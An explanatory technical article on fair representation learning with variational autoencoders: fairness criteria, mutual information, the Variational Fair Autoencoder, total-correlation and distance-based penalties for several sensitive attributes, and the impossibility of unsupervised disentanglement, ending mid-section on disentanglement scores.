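# Fair representations from factorised latent variables: handling several sensitive attributes at once

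## Sensitive attributes, fair representations and variational autoencoders

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that recodes data about people before anyone makes predictions from them. The recoded data should not reveal the sensitive attributes a, which are properties such as sex, age or ethnicity that the predictions should not depend on. A neural network, the encoder, turns each person's record x into a vector of numbers called the latent code or representation. Other people can then train classifiers on the codes without using the original records. One family of methods also divides the code into parts, one for each sensitive attribute, so that a user can delete the parts that should not affect a given decision. These methods build on a model called the variational autoencoder.

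Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, list the sensitive attributes that two American laws, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, protect in housing and lending. Deleting a protected column from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", which are other columns that can predict the deleted one. The usual example is a residential zip code, which can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

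### What counts as a fair prediction

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, 0 and 1, and that 60 applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with 30 in group 1. The target label y is 1 for people who would repay, and the prediction ŷ is 1 when the bank lends. Here are four classifiers the bank might use (the numbers are invented).

| Classifier | Group 0: repayers approved | Group 0: defaulters approved | Group 1: repayers approved | Group 1: defaulters approved | Approval rates, groups 0 and 1 |
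|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 21 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 60% and 28% |
| Demographic parity | 42 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 70 | 45% and 45% |
| Equal opportunity | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 60% and 34% |
| Equalised odds | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 58% and 34% |

Demographic parity requires ŷ to be independent of a. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the size of the violation is

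Δ_DP = | P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) |

which comes to 0.32 for the unconstrained classifier and to zero for the one with equal approval rates.

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to this criterion. First, it permits a bank to pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it picks the same percentage of each. The parity classifier in the table does this to some extent, rejecting 18 people in group 0 who would repay and approving 18 in group 1 who would not. Second, the criterion rules out a perfect predictor whenever the label is correlated with a. A bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would have a Δ_DP of 0.30.

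Their alternatives compare people who have the same true label. Equal opportunity requires P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) to be the same in both groups, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan. The unconstrained classifier fails this test because it approves 90% of repayers in group 0 and 70% in group 1, while the equal-opportunity classifier approves 90% in both. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates for people who would default. The equal-opportunity classifier approves 15% of defaulters in group 0 and 10% in group 1. The last classifier in the table approves 10% in both, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it still has a Δ_DP of 0.24.

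There is no consensus on which fairness criterion is right, and Mehrabi and colleagues cite a proof that some criteria cannot hold at the same time except in special cases. However, demographic parity has a large practical advantage because an encoder can ensure it for classifiers that do not exist yet.

### Why an independent code makes every classifier fair

Write z for the latent code, and suppose that z has the same distribution in both groups. Let g be any classifier that takes z as its only input. The approval rate in group 1 is an average over the codes found there:

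P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) = ∫ P(g(z) = 1) p(z | a = 1) dz

Since p(z | a = 1) and p(z | a = 0) are the same function, replacing the first with the second turns the integral into the approval rate in group 0, so Δ_DP is zero. The argument assumes nothing about g, so it holds even for labels nobody had thought of when the encoder was trained and for a classifier whose builder wants to discriminate. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, give this as the reason to work on representations.

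The guarantee does not cover equalised odds. The parity classifier in the table could use a code that is independent of a, and it still approves 70% of repayers in one group and 90% in the other. Guaranteeing equalised odds would require z to be independent of a among people with the same y.

Exact independence is also hard to reach, so *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, reduces the dependence instead, as a "natural surrogate objective". This has a reasonable mathematical justification. The two groups can differ in the share of their members whose codes fall inside a given region of the latent space. The largest such difference over all regions is an upper bound on Δ_DP for every classifier built on z, so bringing the two distributions closer lowers the bound for all of them.

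### Entropy and mutual information

Most of the methods measure dependence with quantities from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before one has looked at anything else. For a binary attribute that takes one value with probability p, it is

H(a) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

in bits: 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if everyone belongs to the same group. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of a second variable reduces that uncertainty:

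I(z; a) = H(a) − H(a | z)

If the population splits evenly between two groups and an observer can name a person's group from each code with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the code carries 0.53 bits about a. Mutual information equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the joint distribution p(z, a) and the product p(z)p(a). A KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions, and it is zero only if they coincide. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when z and a are independent.

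Processing z cannot add information about a, so a prediction computed from z alone never carries more information about a than z does. This is the earlier result on classifiers, restated in terms of mutual information. However, a small mutual information does not rule out a large gap between groups. The unconstrained bank's decisions carry only about 0.08 bits about the applicant's group, even though their gap is 32 percentage points.

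### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses a record x into a code and a decoder that rebuilds x from that code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced a probabilistic version, the variational autoencoder (VAE).

1. The encoder reads x and puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. Together they define a bell-shaped distribution q(z | x) over the codes that might suit this record.
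2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σε. Written like this, the draw is an ordinary formula in μ and σ, and training can adjust the encoder through it.
3. The decoder reads z and puts out a distribution p(x | z) over possible records, for instance a probability for each yes-or-no column.

There is also a prior, p(z), which is the distribution that codes should follow before anyone has seen a record. Kingma and Welling use a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. Training then maximises, summed over all records,

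L = E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

where the average E runs over codes drawn from q(z | x). The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the true record, so it rewards good reconstruction. The second is a charge for every person whose code distribution departs from the prior. For a single coordinate the charge is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing and conveys nothing about x. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs about 2.3 nats, and it survives training only if it improves the reconstruction by at least as much.

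L is used in place of log p(x), the log-probability of the record under the whole model, because computing log p(x) directly would mean integrating over all possible codes, which is not feasible with neural networks. L equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence between q(z | x) and the model's true distribution of codes given x. This divergence is never negative, so L is called the evidence lower bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that raising L improves the model of the data and also makes the encoder a better approximation of that true distribution. In Kingma and Welling's experiments, a single random draw per record was enough, provided each training step used a batch of about 100 records.

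Fairness depends less on the code of any one person than on how codes are distributed within whole groups. *WiSE-ALE* (2019) describes the aggregate posterior q(z) as "the average of all the individual sample posteriors", which is the distribution of codes over the entire dataset. Averaging over a single group instead gives q(z | a = 0) or q(z | a = 1), and demographic parity holds for every classifier that uses z only if these two distributions match.

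The prior makes no reference to a, but this does not stop the latent variables from encoding it. The KL term in L is computed separately for each person, and Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, treat the mismatch between aggregate posterior and prior as a known failure of VAEs. Suppose a coordinate has mean +1 for men and −1 for women, with σ = 1 for both. Its KL penalty is half a nat per person. If knowing a person's sex helps the decoder by more than that, because many columns of the record vary with sex, training will keep the coordinate.

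### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, removed the decoder's reason to look for the attribute in z by handing it over separately. Their model treats a record as the product of two independent sources, a and z, with the factorised prior p(a)p(z) (they write s for a). The decoder becomes p(x | z, a) and the encoder q(z | x, a), and the objective is otherwise that of a VAE:

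E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL( q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z) )

As the decoder already has a, a copy of it inside z would raise the charge and do nothing for the reconstruction.

This works less well when there is a target label y to predict. Louizos and colleagues warn that if a and y are correlated, a model trained without labels may remove information needed to predict y when it removes a. They therefore added a layer in which z depends on y and on a second latent variable for whatever y does not explain, plus a term that rewards predicting y from z. But a z that predicts y well also predicts whatever is correlated with y. If most people with y = 1 are men, z will contain information about sex regardless of how the prior is factorised.

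Their remedy was a penalty on the difference between the two groups' codes, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = ‖ mean of ψ(z) in group 0 − mean of ψ(z) in group 1 ‖²

Here ψ computes a list of features of each code. If ψ(z) were just z, the penalty would compare the groups' averages, so a group with half its codes at −1 and half at +1 would look the same as a group with all its codes at 0. Louizos and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in Learning Fair Representations, a clustering method published by Zemel and colleagues in 2013. They instead used a Gaussian kernel, which amounts to an infinite list of features. With enough data, the MMD is then zero only if the two distributions are identical. For an attribute with more than two values, the penalty compares each group's codes with those of the whole population.

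They tested the model on three standard datasets: German (1,000 people, credit ratings), Adult (45,222 people, incomes) and Health (147,473 patients, hospital stays). In the main test, which later work calls an audit, they trained the model and then fitted new classifiers, one linear and one a random forest, to predict a from the codes. On Adult, the 2013 clustering method had the best trade-off between accuracy and discrimination, but the random forest could still recover the sensitive attribute from its codes. The Variational Fair Autoencoder removed the attribute best. The paper's text names age as Adult's sensitive attribute, but its plots of the codes are coloured by sex. On Health, even the linear classifier could detect age in the codes when the model used the factorised prior alone. With the MMD penalty, only the random forest beat chance. Accuracy on Health does not measure how useful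 the codes were, because only 15% of the patients went to hospital and every classifier seems to have predicted "no" for everybody.

The clearest figures come from photographs of 38 people's faces, where the attribute to remove was the direction of the light. A random forest predicted the direction correctly 95% of the time from the raw images and 44% of the time from the codes, while accuracy in recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%. Removing the lighting information helped recognition because lighting is unrelated to a person's identity. The 44% is still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common directions.

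The MMD penalty was still in use in 2026. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary VAE with a one-number code on law-school records and found that the code "heavily encodes the sensitive attribute", race. A predictor that used only the code violated demographic parity 69% as much as an unconstrained model did. Adding an MMD penalty in training reduced this to about 1%, while the prediction error rose from almost the same as the unconstrained model's to 4% above it. On data about crime in American communities, the same penalty cut the violation from 35% to 0.1%, but the error rose much more, from 34% above the unconstrained model's to 63% above. The amount of sensitive information left after such removal and the resulting loss of accuracy vary a good deal between datasets.

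### More than one attribute

All of this concerns one attribute, and fairness on each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness on their combinations. Suppose a bank has 400 applicants, with 100 each of young men, older men, young women and older women, and lends to every young man and every older woman but to nobody else. Men, women, young people and older people all have an approval rate of 50%, so Δ_DP is zero for both sex and age, yet the rate is 100% in two of the four subgroups and 0% in the other two. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Parity across all the combinations does guarantee parity for each attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes. A code z would therefore have to be independent of all the attributes jointly.

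With k binary attributes, there are 2^k full combinations, in which every attribute has a definite value. That is 8 combinations for three attributes and 1,024 for ten. Counting groups that leave some attributes open, such as women of any age, brings the total to 3^k − 1, or 26 for three attributes. The total is higher still when attributes have more than two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which multiply to 2,520 subgroups.

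When there are many sensitive attributes, most subgroups can have few or no records. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, counted the subgroups in common test datasets. Adult has 16 subgroups with four binary attributes. All of them occur, and only two hold 1% of the records or less. Communities, a dataset of 1,994 records about American communities, has 262,144 possible subgroups with 18 attributes. Only 1,180 of them occur, and 1,175 of those hold at most 19 records each.

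This is a problem for the obvious extension of the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which would treat all the attributes together as one attribute with 2^k values. The MMD penalty needs a sample of codes from every group, and a batch of 100 records cannot cover 1,180 groups. Papers in neighbouring fields reject the same approach for the same reasons: *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls it insufficient because the number of groups grows while the samples in each shrink, and *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) also cites the computational burden.

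The other difficulty is that someone has to choose the sensitive attribute before training. Creager and colleagues, whose Flexibly Fair VAE gives each attribute its own removable coordinate, observed that earlier fair representations could serve many target labels but only the one attribute chosen at the start. A lender that must ignore sex in one decision, age in another and both in a third would need three encoders. With k attributes there are 2^k − 1 non-empty combinations, which is 7 for three attributes and 262,143 for the 18 in Communities. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that existing methods still typically fit a separate model for each downstream task, and it treats gender, race and age as three tasks in its test on income data from Alabama.

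## Penalties that make latent variables independent

The MMD penalty of the Variational Fair Autoencoder needs a sample of codes from every group, and with several attributes most groups are too small to supply one. The alternative is to divide the code into one part per attribute, which works only if the parts are independent. The penalties that enforce this independence come from research on disentangled representations, most of which deals with images and uses no labels. That research aims to make one coordinate follow an object's position, for example, and another its size.

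### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term of the variational autoencoder by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

They derived this from a limit on capacity, under which the model should reconstruct x as well as possible while the KL term stays below ε. The multiplier β enforces that limit. The best β depends on the dataset and the network, so they chose it with a disentanglement score or by looking at the pictures. In their figures β is 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

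The push towards independence comes from the prior p(z), whose coordinates are independent. If the aggregate posterior q(z) matched the prior exactly, its coordinates would be independent too. A larger β penalises any departure from the prior more heavily.

The same multiplier increases the penalty for storing any information in the code. With β = 4, the coordinate that had a penalty of 2.3 nats in an ordinary VAE has a penalty of 9.3. The code tends to lose fine details of an image first. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the effect as a narrower bottleneck. If β is too high, the code holds too little information about the image to recover the true factors.

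### Splitting the divergence into three terms

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out which part of the KL term produces the independence. Number the records from 1 to N and write q(z_j) for the distribution of the j-th coordinate over the whole dataset. For record n, the KL term is the average of log q(z | x_n) − log p(z). Adding and subtracting log q(z) and log ∏ q(z_j) changes nothing, but it allows a regrouping:

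log [q(z | x_n) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x_n) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ q(z_j)] + Σ log [q(z_j) / p(z_j)]

The last sum relies on the prior being a product over coordinates. Averaging over all records and their codes turns each logarithm into a divergence:

average KL = I(z; n) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j) ) + Σ KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) )

I(z; n) is the index-code mutual information, which measures how well the code identifies the record it came from. It is at most log₂ N, or about 15.5 bits for the 45,222 people in Adult. KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j) ) is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The remaining sum is the coordinate-wise divergence, which keeps each coordinate's distribution close to its prior.

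β-VAE multiplies all three by β. Chen and colleagues argued that only the total correlation needs the extra weight, and they called the resulting model β-TCVAE. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed an equivalent objective, FactorVAE, which leaves the VAE as it is and subtracts γ times the total correlation.

A small example shows why it helps to penalise this term separately. Suppose the data consist of two equally common kinds of record and the encoder uses σ = 1 throughout. It could place the two kinds around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which makes the coordinates dependent, or around (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), where only the first coordinate distinguishes the kinds and the two coordinates are independent. Both arrangements carry the same information and have a KL penalty of exactly 1 nat per record. The β-VAE objective is therefore the same for both at any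 value of β, while an extra penalty on total correlation is lower for the independent one.

Penalising only this term also preserves reconstruction quality. On images of simple 2D shapes, Kim and Mnih's best setting of FactorVAE had the same reconstruction error as β-VAE with β = 4 but a higher disentanglement score (0.82 against 0.73).

The role of the index-code term is less clear. Some researchers want to drop the penalty on it so that the code can hold more information, while others think the penalty makes the code compact. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference when they set the term's weight to zero, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the question as controversial.

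For fairness, there is a more specific reason not to rely on the whole KL term. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, point out that the term is an upper bound on I(z; a), so raising β reduces the sensitive information in the code. But the term also bounds the sum I(z; a) + I(z; x | a), so raising β also reduces I(z; x | a), the information the code carries about a person beyond the sensitive attribute.

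### Total correlation in a small case

Take a code with two binary coordinates. Each is 1 for half the population, and the two agree for 80% of people.

| Pair (z₁, z₂) | Joint probability | Product of marginals | Ratio | Ideal discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.615 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.615 |

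If the coordinates were independent, every pair would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ratio column compares the real probability with that figure, and the total correlation is the average logarithm of the ratio over real pairs:

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

For two coordinates, total correlation equals mutual information, so knowing one coordinate removes 0.278 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the other.

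We can count how often each of four possible pairs occurs, but a real code has perhaps ten continuous coordinates, and q(z) is then a mixture of N bell curves, one per record. Evaluating q(z) for a single code requires a pass through the whole dataset, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE use estimates.

### FactorVAE: a discriminator and shuffled codes

Kim and Mnih avoid computing q(z) by training a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates are independent.

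1. The encoder turns a batch of records into codes. These are samples from q(z).
2. The program takes a second batch of codes and shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch. A shuffled code might have its first coordinate from one person and its second from another. Each coordinate keeps its own distribution, but the link between coordinates is gone, so these are approximately samples from ∏ q(z_j).
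3. The discriminator learns to output D(z), the probability that a code is real.
4. The encoder and decoder take a step on the VAE objective minus γ times the average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over real codes.

The last step works because, with equal numbers of real and shuffled codes, the best possible discriminator outputs q(z) / (q(z) + ∏ q(z_j)). In the small case above, this is 1.6 / 2.6 = 0.615 for an agreeing pair and 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.286 for a disagreeing pair. Dividing D by 1 − D recovers the ratios 1.6 and 0.4, and their average logarithm is again 0.278 bits. Even this discriminator is right only 65% of the time, because half of the shuffled pairs agree by chance.

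A weaker discriminator gives a wrong estimate. For example, a logistic regression that adds a contribution from z₁ to one from z₂ outputs 0.5 for every pair, because each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in the real and shuffled codes. The estimated total correlation is then zero bits, and the encoder gets no signal to change. Kim and Mnih used a network with six layers of 1,000 units each, although smaller ones also worked. They found that it still consistently underestimated the true total correlation on the 2D shapes. The true value nevertheless fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to train the encoder. An overconfident discriminator would overestimate the total correlation. If it output 0.9 for agreeing pairs and 0.1 for the others, the estimate would be 1.9 bits, although two binary coordinates can share at most one bit.

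Batch size matters because a shuffled pair in a batch of M codes has a 1 in M chance of taking both coordinates from the same person. With batches of two, half of the "independent" pairs are real ones, and an ideal discriminator would give an estimate of 0.078 bits instead of 0.278. With batches of 64, the size Kim and Mnih used, the estimate would be 0.270.

Training can become unstable when the codes have many dimensions, because the real and shuffled codes may hardly overlap and a strong discriminator then separates them almost perfectly. This problem is familiar from networks that compare images in the same way. Kim and Mnih avoided it by comparing codes of at most ten coordinates, and they report stable training. For fairness, though, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training, in which two networks work against each other as they do here, can be unstable and sometimes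 counterproductive.

The network's design matters too. Chen and colleagues report that FactorVAE did worse than plain β-VAE on 2D shapes when the networks had only fully connected layers, even though they tuned its penalty weight and trained it for twice as many steps. FactorVAE competes with their own method, so the result deserves some caution. It is still relevant here because records about people usually come as tables, which lack the spatial structure that convolutional layers exploit, so networks for them usually have fully connected layers.

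### β-TCVAE: an estimate from the batch

Chen and colleagues do without the discriminator and estimate q(z) from the records in the current batch. Kim and Mnih had found that the obvious way to do this, drawing a code and averaging the encoder's bell curves over a separate batch of records, fails. During training, the bell curves became so narrow that they stopped overlapping in ten dimensions. The code then lay in the tails of all of them, and the estimate of q(z) was close to zero. The estimated densities of single coordinates stayed reasonable because bell curves overlap much more in one dimension. As a result, the estimated total correlation was negative even with a batch of 10,000, although total correlation is a divergence and can never be negative.

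The remedy is to make sure that the record a code came from is in the batch. For the code z_i of the i-th record in a batch of M, the estimate is

log q(z_i) ≈ log [ (1 / NM) Σ q(z_i | x_m) ]

where the sum runs over the batch, and the same formula applied to one coordinate at a time gives log q(z_j). The result is biased. On average it lies below the true value of log q(z), and the errors in the joint and single-coordinate estimates do not cancel. Suppose there are 1,000 records and two coordinates whose codes carry no information at all. The true total correlation is zero, but the formula gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

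The factor 1/NM does not affect the direction of the encoder's updates, because N and M stay fixed during training and the factor only adds a constant to the penalty. However, the penalty's value does not show how dependent the coordinates are, so checking independence afterwards requires another measurement, such as an audit.

Small batches and high dimension cause a second problem, which the constant does not explain. When the bell curves no longer overlap, the sum for the joint density shrinks to a single term, the density of the code under its own record. The penalty then measures how much each coordinate reveals about the record, and no longer measures the dependence between coordinates. The method behaves much like β-VAE, because it penalises information itself. This may be why Kim and Mnih, who also tried evaluating the batch estimate on codes from the batch itself, got a trade-off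 similar to β-VAE's.

Chen and colleagues saw better results. They used large batches to limit the bias, but smaller ones still worked on computer-generated faces. They also derived a stratified version, which estimates q(z) without bias and becomes exact when the batch is the whole dataset. The logarithm of that estimate is still biased, and in practice the stratified version did about as well as the simple one.

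One of their tests is relevant to data about people, where factors are rarely independent. They trained on faces whose two pose angles were unevenly distributed or dependent on each other, with the most common combination up to four times as likely as the rarest. β-TCVAE could still separate the two angles in every configuration, but fewer of its runs succeeded than with evenly distributed data.

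### From single coordinates to latent parts

Disentanglement research penalises dependence between all coordinates. A fair representation needs less, because nobody has to edit the coordinates of the non-sensitive part z one by one. Creager and colleagues therefore apply the total correlation to parts:

KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ q(b_j) )

The estimate uses Kim and Mnih's discriminator with a different shuffle, which moves z across the batch as one block and each sensitive coordinate b_j separately. The coordinates within z may then depend on each other as much as the data require. This regrouping still accounts for all the dependence, since the total correlation of all the coordinates equals the total correlation between the parts plus the total correlation within each part.

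*README* (2020) applies the same estimate to a code with three parts, and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies it to codes made of discrete symbols.

Total correlation can detect dependence that penalties comparing two coordinates at a time miss. Let b₁ and b₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let b₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Every pair is independent, so a pairwise penalty is zero, but any two determine the third, so the total correlation is 1 bit. Sex, age and lending decisions had the same pattern at the bank that lent only to young men and older women.

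A total correlation of zero does not guarantee a useful representation. If the encoder ignores x and always outputs the prior, the coordinates are independent but carry no information about x. Higgins and colleagues note that independent coordinates need not correspond to meaningful factors, and Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, concludes that learning such factors without any labels is theoretically impossible. Creager and colleagues use the sensitive attributes as labels to fix what each b_j encodes. This step is essential because the penalty measures only the dependence between z and b, not between z and a. If b_j captures a person's age only roughly, z can be independent of b_j and still reveal something about age.

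### Distance covariance

Several fairness methods compare the code with the sensitive attribute directly, using measures that need no discriminator. Liu and colleagues built a variational autoencoder called FairDisCo around one of these, which they call distance covariance. It adds up the squared differences between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals:

V²(z, a) = Σ_k ∫ ( p(z, a = k) − p(z) p(a = k) )² dz

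Like mutual information, V² is zero exactly when z and a are independent. In the two-coordinate case above, each of the four probabilities differs from 0.25 by 0.15, so V² = 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. Liu and colleagues also show that near independence, mutual information is roughly half of V² with each squared difference divided by the probability of its cell. Here this is ½ × 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.18 nats, against a true value of 0.193 nats (0.278 bits).

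The integral is practical to compute because it has an exact formula. Each person's code distribution is a bell curve, so each group's distribution is a mixture of bell curves, and the squared distance between two mixtures is a sum over pairs of people in the batch. The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size and linearly with the number of coordinates and the number of attribute values. Liu and colleagues report that FairDisCo achieves near-perfect demographic parity, with up to 14.9% higher accuracy than the best competing method at that level of fairness.

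The formula has a weakness when groups are small. Written out by group, it becomes

V²(z, a) = Σ_k p_k² (1 − p_k)² ∫ ( p(z | a = k) − p(z | a ≠ k) )² dz

where p_k is the share of people in group k. A group that makes up half the population has a weight of 0.0625. One that makes up 1% has a weight of about 0.0001, which is more than 600 times smaller. The codes of a small subgroup could therefore differ a great deal from everyone else's and barely affect the penalty. The size of the integral also depends on the length of the code. For standard normal codes, the integral of the squared density falls by a factor of about 3.5 with each added coordinate, so the penalty weight needs new tuning whenever the length changes.

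The name can cause confusion, because statisticians normally use "distance covariance" for a different quantity, due to Székely and colleagues. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses that version as a fairness penalty. It takes pairs of people and asks whether those whose codes are far apart also tend to be far apart in the sensitive attribute:

DC(z, a) = E[ |z − z′| |a − a′| ] − 2 E[ |z − z′| |a − a″| ] + E|z − z′| E|a − a′|

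Here (z, a) and (z′, a′) belong to two people drawn at random, and a″ to a third. For two binary variables coded as 0 and 1, both definitions give the same number, 0.09 in the example, but for continuous codes they differ. The Székely version is computed from distances between samples and assumes no particular shape for the distributions. *Fairness via Independence* (2024) criticises FairDisCo for relying on normal distributions and develops a conditional version of the measure.

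Distance-based penalties can also reduce dependence between latent components. *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) uses distance correlation, a normalised form of the Székely measure, between the components of codes for people in a network. Its formula compares only matching coordinates, so it would not penalise dependence between, for example, the first coordinate of one component and the second coordinate of another.

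### Kernel measures

The MMD penalty of Louizos and colleagues belongs to a family of measures that use a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Expanding the square in its definition gives

MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k across the groups)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is small when two people from different groups are about as similar as two people from the same group. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends this to any pair of variables, including continuous attributes such as age in years, by computing the MMD between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals. Székely's distance covariance corresponds to HSIC with a kernel built from distances.

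FairDisCo's measure is close to MMD as well. Liu and colleagues show that for codes made of bell curves, the exact MMD with a Gaussian kernel has nearly the same formula as their measure, except that it adds a fixed amount to every variance. In effect, the kernel blurs the codes before they are compared. A wide kernel can blur away real differences between the groups, while with a very narrow one, hardly any two codes count as similar.

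Comparing every pair in a batch of 100 takes 10,000 kernel evaluations. Louizos and colleagues avoided this by replacing the kernel with 500 random cosine features of each code and comparing the two groups' averages of those features. This is faster but does not help with small groups. The formula above also compares each code with itself, which always gives 1. If a batch contains only five members of a group, these self-comparisons alone add 0.2 to the group's average, and the penalty stays above zero even when the two distributions are identical.

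## Fairness of disentangled representations learned without sensitive labels

FactorVAE and similar models train on the records x alone. This could be useful for fairness, because organisations often do not record sensitive attributes, sometimes for privacy reasons. If a model put sex in one coordinate and age in another without any labels, we could leave out both coordinates when training a classifier for an unrelated target label.

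### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a separation from x alone. If two or more independent factors c₁, c₂, … generate the data, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(c) has the same distribution as c, although every coordinate of f(c) depends on every factor. The proof constructs these functions in four steps.

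1. Replace each factor by its rank in the population, as a number between 0 and 1. The ranks have a uniform distribution.
2. Convert each rank into the value of a standard normal variable with that rank.
3. Rotate the result in such a way that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, so the rotation does not change their joint distribution.
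4. Undo steps 2 and 1 for each coordinate, which restores the original distributions.

A decoder that inverts f and then applies the original decoder produces the same distribution of records. A method that uses only x therefore cannot distinguish c from f(c), and a code that separates the factors in one set mixes those in the other.

Take two independent standard normal factors, where c₁ is a person's age on a suitable scale and c₂ is some other trait. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

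u₁ = (c₁ − c₂) / √2 and u₂ = (c₁ + c₂) / √2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent, so a penalty on total correlation is zero for both codes. But u₁ and u₂ each have a correlation of 0.71 with age, or 0.5 bits of mutual information. Deleting c₁ from the first code removes age completely, while deleting either coordinate of the second code leaves 0.5 bits about age in the other.

The theorem leaves open whether separation can work in practice, because real data have structure and a network's design may favour one solution over another. Locatello and colleagues argued that researchers working on disentanglement should state which of these built-in preferences, called inductive biases, their methods rely on.

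### How often the methods succeed

They then tested six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. Four of the datasets are versions of the same simple 2D shapes, and the other three show 3D scenes, cars and toys. The true factors, such as colour and position, are known for every image.

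The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

It is also hard to pick out the runs that happened to turn out well without using labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated total correlation did not reliably identify them. When the researchers took the settings that had scored best on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59% of trials if the disentanglement score was the same for both datasets, and in 55% if the score was different too.

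They also found that as the penalty strength rose, the total correlation of the sampled codes z = μ + σε generally fell, while that of the means μ generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly; the other penalties apply to the sampled codes. Noise is a likely explanation for the difference. If the means of two coordinates are perfectly correlated but vary by only 0.1 from record to record, adding noise with σ = 1 reduces the correlation of the samples to about 0.01. This affects anyone who builds a classifier on these codes, because people normally use the means as the representation, and the means don't contain this noise.

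### Disentanglement scores

Disentanglement scores compare the code with the true factors, so computing them requires labels even if training did not. Two of these scores matter most for the fairness results.

DCI Disentanglement measures whether each coordinate is useful for only one factor. It starts from a set of classifiers, each of which predicts one factor from the whole code, and records how much each classifier relies on each coordinate. The score is

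DCI = Σ_j w_j (1 − H_j)

where H_j is the entropy of coordinate j's importance across the factors, scaled to a maximum of 1, and w_j is that coordinate's share of the total importance. With two factors, a coordinate that has 90% of its importance for age and 10% for sex contributes 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, weighted by w_j.

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) checks whether each factor has one coordinate to itself. For K factors,

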